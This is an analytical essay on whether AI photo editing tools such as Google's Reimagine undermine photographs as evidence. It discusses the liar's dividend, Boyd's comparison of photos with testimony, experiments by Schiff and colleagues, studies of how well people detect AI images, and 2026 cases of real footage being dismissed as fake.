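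Google Messages had begun showing Content Credentials by September. The recipient presses on a picture, taps "Info" and looks for "How this was made". Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, cautioned that this shows a file's history, not whether the picture is real or fake. On 7 October, Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a separate Google service for checking whether content came from Google's or its partners' AI tools. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models*, reported that the service would work with Apple's models "soon".

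Google made editing easier over the same period. The post that announced Content Credentials for Google Photos also introduced conversational editing, which lets users type or say "make it better". In July 2026, three weeks before the Pixel 11 went on sale, Google Photos gained a camera shortcut that made AI edits even faster, as Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google Photos fixes a stupidly annoying step for AI edits*.

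Google described the labels as part of its commitment to transparency and responsible AI. It said it was acting on feedback in general and did not credit Jeong or The Verge. On 21 August 2024, the day before Jeong's essay appeared, PetaPixel published a promise from Google to "fine-tune our approach for adding transparency around edits".

### Whether Google was to blame

Jerry Hildenbrand, an editor at Android Central, thought Google did not deserve the criticism. In *The Pixel 9 isn't the only way to make unhinged AI pictures*, he said he had used Bing to find several websites that would draw a chicken committing an act of terrorism, which Google's tools refused to do. He argued that people with bad motives had always made bad pictures, and that AI only saved them "five minutes learning a different way". He considered Google a fair target in general, but called it "bad journalism" to pretend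 that Google is at fault for what bad people do. He was responding to the press coverage and did not name Jeong.

Jeong's essay had acknowledged that Google was not alone, mentioning "similar features already available on competing devices" in a passage quoted by The Brooks Review. She later said that Google had gone further than its rivals with fewer safeguards. Hildenbrand's chicken is also a poor comparison for Reimagine, because the picture was generated from scratch. Naaman and Mantzarlis worried about real photos with one false addition. Fact-checkers often compare a picture's landmarks, street signs and weather with other records, and a Reimagine edit of a real street would pass that test.

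People outside journalism also objected to the tool. The Media Leader's *‘Very disturbing things’* reports that Sebastiaan de With, who designed the camera app Halide, called it "deeply disturbing" on Threads and asked whether anyone at Google wondered if their work benefits humanity. De With was a competitor, and was writing about Reimagine, not Jeong's essay. Sarah Salter, an advertising executive at Wavemaker UK, told the same publication that she saw "huge creative potential" but wished Google had tried the tool on a small group first. Hamid Habib, an advertising executive at Havas Media Group, told it that he was not worried and doubted that "someone playing on their Pixel" would bring down society.

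Robin Rendle, who had responded to Jeong by calling such editing immoral, went further than the other critics, writing that "there are only shady applications for it". That is too strong, because Google's own suggestion of adding wildflowers to a field is harmless in a picture for the living-room wall. The blogger Ben Werdmuller had responded to Rendle that a ban was impractical because "the cat is out of the bag". Werdmuller expected even signed credentials for news photographs to start an arms race with people who try to get around them.

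Hildenbrand and Werdmuller both reasoned from the fact that such tools were already available. That is a good reason not to expect a law to get rid of them, but a weaker excuse for a company deciding what to build into its phones. Naaman and Mantzarlis had asked for much less than a ban. They wanted Google to pause Reimagine for a few months, until officials had certified the results of the 2024 American election. Google was still offering Reimagine two weeks after the vote.

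Google did withdraw a similar tool in 2026. Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that Google let users of Google Earth generate AI satellite images on 30 July and removed the feature a day later. People had been sharing screenshots of generated images that appeared to break Google's rules. According to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), the company pointed out that the images had watermarks and had never appeared in the main view of Google Earth, but it wanted stronger safeguards before bringing the tool back. Google's explanation, quoted by Search Engine Journal, was that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world", which is much the same case Jeong had made about photographs.

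### Whether Google answered "head on"

In November 2024, Marketplace asked Jeong what Google had said about her essay. She replied that the company had repeated its commitment to safeguards but that "we just haven't gotten a really head on response". This was a fair description of Moriconi's statement, which addresses offensive content but not trust in photographs.

In the *On Point* interview eight weeks later, Chakrabarti asked whether Google bears any responsibility for making its tools as hard as possible to use for misinformation. She did not mention Jeong's essay. Reynolds said that the creator and the audience of a picture both contribute to its meaning, and that labels are needed. Chakrabarti objected that she was asking about facts. Reynolds never said how much of the responsibility was Google's.

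Reynolds did address the default assumption about photographs, arguing that people "always should have been skeptical of images", whoever publishes them, including the photograph at the top of a New York Times article. This answers part of Jeong's essay, in which she treated people's trust in photographs as valuable and feared its loss.

But Jeong worried mainly about people whose photographs are real, and Reynolds had no advice for them. A landlord who follows his recommendation will doubt the tenant's picture of the leak. Google's most useful response to this problem came later in 2025, when the Pixel 10 began attaching a signed record to its photos, though Google did not present this as a reply to Jeong. A tenant with that phone can now send a picture with proof that a camera took it, but the landlord has to open the record to see the proof and may choose not to.

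## Whether photographs lose their value as evidence

People were calling real photos fake before Google released Reimagine, and two law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, had called the advantage of doing so the "liar's dividend". Jeong starts from the same behaviour but goes much further, predicting that people will assume by default that a photo is fake.

### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, surveyed the harm that realistic AI forgeries could do. Most of it comes from people believing in events that never happened. One of their examples is a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, which was doctored so that the shooting target González was tearing up looked like the US Constitution.

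They called the liar's dividend "different in kind" because the liar denies a genuine recording by calling it a deepfake. The liar doesn't need to make or show a fake, since it is enough that the audience knows such fakes exist. The dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". This is awkward for The Verge, whose tests taught readers how easy faking had become, and for Jeong, who recommended more conversation about it, because warning people about fakes also tends to make false denials more plausible.

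For example, on 11 August 2024, two days before Google announced Reimagine, Donald Trump wrote that Kamala Harris, his opponent in the presidential election, had "A.I.'d" a photo of the crowd that met her plane in Detroit. He said nobody had been there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump, railing about crowd sizes …* (2024), a campaign worker took the photo, and journalists on the tarmac also documented the crowd. Hany Farid ran the picture through two detection models and found no sign of AI.

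Michigan Public's *Why false claims … matter* (2024) adds that people on social media had pointed to distorted hands, but the distortion came from a low-resolution copy. When a reporter asked Trump about the claim three days later, he answered, "I can't say what was there." A law review article, *Deepest Fakes* (2026), cites the episode to show that deepfakes drove the news "even in their absence".

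### From a tactic to a default assumption

The liar's dividend requires someone to lie, whereas Jeong's prediction also covers viewers with nobody to protect, such as one who decides that a police video must be AI-generated. Chesney and Citron partly anticipated this when they wrote that knowledge of deepfakes gives people an excuse to reject true information they dislike. Ten days before Jeong's essay, the law professor Rick Hasen also warned that voters who think anything might be fake will stop trusting their own judgement, as Michigan Public reported. Jeong went further by predicting that it would become reasonable to presume a photo fake, even for someone with no motive to do so.

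When someone falsely calls a real photo fake, it helps to expose the lie, which is what Farid and the reporters in Detroit tried to do. But if people start to assume that photos are fake, honest people have to prove theirs are real even when nobody is lying about them.

Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica proposed a related idea, "deep doubt", in September 2024. The Hustle's *What's the 'deep doubt' era?* describes it as a time when people question everything they see online, and says Edwards was building on the liar's dividend. Questioning a photo is milder than presuming it fake, since someone who doubts it might accept a second photo as confirmation. The difference may matter little to a tenant who sends a photo of a damaged roof, because a landlord who doubts the photo doesn't fix the roof either.

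### Trusting the person behind the photo

The philosopher Kenneth Boyd made the main argument against this concern in *Has AI Made Photos Untrustworthy?* (2024), which responded to The Verge's coverage but did not name Jeong. He granted that AI editing is open to everyone in a way Photoshop isn't, but denied that this undermines photographs as evidence.

Boyd argues that a photo could be conclusive by itself only if looking at it were like seeing the event. But photographers choose what to show and what to leave out, so viewers have always had to ask who took a picture, why, and whether that person is trustworthy. Now they also have to ask whether that person would use AI to mislead them. Boyd compares photos with testimony. Anyone can lie, often convincingly, yet people keep relying on each other's word, and an eyewitness can still settle a trial.

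The comparison shows that photos can still serve as evidence in the way testimony does. Jeong feared exactly this outcome, in which a photo is only as credible as the person vouching for it. She and Boyd disagree more about the past, because Boyd holds that photographs "never served this role" of evidence independent of other people. The old internet saying "pics or it didn't happen", which Marketplace recalled when introducing Jeong, suggests otherwise. People would have little reason to demand a picture from someone they doubted if it were worth no more than that person's word.

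Boyd uses the Detroit photo as evidence for his view. He says few people took Trump's claim seriously, because Trump had a history of lying about photographs and there were many witnesses. Boyd may underestimate how many people did, since Trump's supporters had repeated the claim and Farid was troubled that people were still arguing about it a week after the rally.

Others gave similar advice without addressing Jeong. On Daring Fireball, John Gruber had recommended relying on trusted sources, in response to her colleagues Welch and Weatherbed. Farid told WBUR that he isn't inherently sceptical of a picture in The New York Times or on the BBC, because their staff know something about it before they publish it, but that he doubts pictures online when he doesn't know who supplied them. Once he knows the source, he said, he has "a pretty good prior", meaning a good idea of how likely the picture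 is to be real before he examines it.

The arts student's point about communities that already distrusted the police was also about judging sources. In *No One is ready for this*, the student added that colonial powers used photographs as racist propaganda, and that manufacturers did not correct colour film for darker skin until the 1990s. Both examples support Boyd's point that photographs always depended on the people and companies that made them.

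### The pool and the source

A hypothetical example helps explain how Jeong and Boyd can both reason well and still disagree. If 1,000 real photos and 10 convincing fakes are circulating, a viewer who knows nothing about a photo's source should think it about 99% likely to be real (1,000 out of 1,010). If there are 1,000 fakes, the chance falls to 50%.

If a photo comes from a news agency known to fake one in every 1,000 photos it publishes, it is 99.9% likely to be real, however many fakes other people make. Boyd judges a photo by how reliable its source is, whereas Jeong considers how common fakes are among all photos.

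Even with 1,000 fakes, a guess that a photo is fake is no more likely to be right than a guess that it is real. Jeong's default assumption that a photo is fake would be accurate only if fakes outnumbered real photos, which seems unlikely across all photography. Fakes can easily outnumber real photos of a single subject, though. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, Farid saw fake pictures of the Hollywood sign in flames within 24 hours. A viewer could reasonably have presumed that any picture of the burning sign was fake while still trusting a friend's holiday photos.

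Checking photos also helps. Suppose that 90% of real photos pass some check, such as a comparison with other people's pictures, and only 10% of fakes do. With 1,000 of each in circulation, 900 real photos and 100 fakes will pass, so a photo that passes is 90% likely to be real. But someone has to do the checking, and 100 real photos will fail.

### The anonymous bystander

Boyd's approach may work for most photographs, but it works least well for the pictures that mattered most to Jeong, bystanders' videos of police killings. A stranger's new account has no record to judge. Unlike Boyd's eyewitness at a trial, someone who posts a video anonymously does not have to give a name or answer questions. If viewers judge only by the source, many will believe the police officer over someone they have never heard of. These videos were valuable because they could persuade people who trusted the police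 and knew nothing about the person filming.

Corroboration is the best remedy. If several strangers film the same event from different places, a viewer doesn't have to trust any one of them. Farid pointed to the many other pictures of the Detroit crowd for the same reason. Corroboration isn't possible this way when only one person filmed the event.

Courts can check evidence in more ways than an ordinary viewer can, but Farid told WBUR that they are struggling. A court has to deal with whatever evidence the parties introduce, whereas an insurer can require customers to use a particular app. Farid said that people email him to ask whether police body-camera footage is genuine, and that he worries far more about someone going to jail on fake evidence than about the Hollywood sign.

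Starling Lab's *The Post-Photographic Age Is Here. What Does That Mean for Trust?* (2026) calls the assumption that a photograph is proof "obsolete". That seems too strong, partly because of the history in the same article. People were also sceptical of early photographs, and over decades societies developed expert authentication, standards for admitting photos in court, and records of who had handled the evidence. Those procedures connect a photo to people who can vouch for it, much as Boyd recommends.

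### Politicians who cry fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether false claims of fakery help politicians. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive remark. Most read about it, but 3,467 watched a video. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation or the video a deepfake. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

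Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table shows how much support for the politician changed, compared with when the politician said nothing. The changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Schiff and colleagues treat 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
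| Nobody can know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Opponents are to blame | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant change | +0.14 |

In the 2021 tests with text, the claims reduced the share of participants who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. They mostly failed against video. This would be expected if people still presumed that video was real, so it supports Jeong's account of the old default assumption.

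The study gives less support to her forecast. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments, yet appealing to general uncertainty still didn't work against video. Knowing about fakes was not enough to make people reject what they saw. But Schiff and colleagues didn't test still photos, and they finished almost two years before Reimagine came out.

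In a text-based experiment, the researchers also compared the claim that nobody can know what is true with an apology and a plain denial. The claim gained more support than the apology, but not significantly more than the denial. The liar's dividend may therefore be little more than the old advantage of denying everything, which would be consistent with Boyd's view. In another experiment, a fact-check removed the gain in support.

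Some researchers think people exaggerate the danger of misinformation in general. As Schiff and colleagues summarise the argument, false news is a small part of what most people read, it mainly reaches committed partisans, and readers allow for bias. The argument is more reassuring about how many people fakes will fool than about trust in real photos, because a person can dismiss a real photo without ever having believed a fake.

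### How well people tell real photos from fakes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, asked 192 people to judge whether images were real. Each person saw 120 images, half of them real. Some of the images had passed through social media, and others were scans or photographs of a print or screen. Participants used a large, sharp display and had no time limit. For some participants, the real photos came from news agencies and organisations such as the United Nations. People did worse on the shared and copied images than on the originals, but improved significantly after briefly learning from examples.

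The participants knew they were looking for fakes, and half the images were fake. People scrolling through a friend's photos have less reason to be suspicious. The experiment measured how well people judge photos when asked to, which is different from what they assume when nobody asks.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used pictures much closer to the tenant's leaking roof. They collected 200 real photos of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as damaged furniture, dented cars and spoiled food, and had six AI image generators imitate each one. The 136 participants correctly told real photos from AI images 64.8% of the time overall. On images from the two best generators they scored 48.5% and 51%, no better than guessing.

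Tan and colleagues gave the same task to four AI models. The models never called a real photo fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best generators. If half the photos a landlord received were such fakes, a "real" verdict from a model like these would raise the chance that a photo was genuine from 50% to less than 52%.

Results vary greatly with the choice of images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) deliberately used difficult ones, and its 165 participants averaged 54% accuracy. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged about 85% on portraits. No single figure therefore describes how well people spot AI images, but the low scores on ordinary damage are a problem for both tenants and landlords.

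### Real pictures under suspicion in 2026

In January 2026, federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Days later, a video surfaced of an earlier encounter between Pretti and the Department of Homeland Security, and many people replying to it insisted that it was AI. Adam Rose, a fellow at Starling Lab, described this in a commentary for the journalism nonprofit Poynter (2026). The commenters behaved much like the viewer Jeong had imagined fourteen months earlier. Rose doesn't say how many there were, and nobody can tell from a comment whether its writer believed the claim.

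That month Trump also posted a photo of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in handcuffs. Journalists hesitated to accept it as real. Rose partly blamed earlier posts altered with AI, and noted that The New York Times got little help from detection tools. Boyd's reasoning fits this case better than Jeong's, because the journalists knew who had posted the photo and that was a reason for caution.

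Another of Rose's examples involved no AI. Trump had confused Greenland with Iceland on video, and when a reporter brought up the remarks, the White House press secretary replied, "No he didn't." Schiff and colleagues had found it hard to distinguish this kind of plain denial from a claim of misinformation.

Rose concluded that until the big platforms show where pictures come from, "doubt will remain the default". He didn't mention Jeong, but he treated her forecast as if it had already come true. A few episodes from one tense month can't establish that doubt is the default for most viewers or most photographs.

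### Toledano and Osterreicher

Phillip Toledano, a conceptual artist who works with AI, took the same view with less regret in The Washington Post on 18 January 2026. PetaPixel's *Photography's Truth Is Under Attack and Giving Up Is Not an Option* quotes him as writing that people had believed the camera for roughly 150 years and that this era was over. He suggested that truth might again become "local, not universal", settled within groups that people trust.

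Mickey Osterreicher, the lawyer for the National Press Photographers Association, replied in a letter to the newspaper. He agreed that photographs had never been immune to manipulation, but said they carried "a presumption of good faith and verifiability". In his view, this presumption rested on professional standards and consequences for breaking them. Governments were already dismissing authentic pictures as fake, and he thought accepting the collapse of trust in photographs as inevitable would help them.

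Neither was writing about Jeong. Like her, Osterreicher believed the old presumption was worth having, but he wanted photographers to defend it. His defence relies on professional photographers, however, and most people who film police killings aren't professionals.

The photojournalist Brian Palmer told PetaPixel that investigators can question the person who held the camera, look at that person's record, and compare the footage with what others captured. Bystanders can answer questions too if they come forward, but someone who has just filmed federal agents killing a man may have good reason to stay anonymous. Rose warned that revealing even a phone's serial number could endanger a whistleblower.
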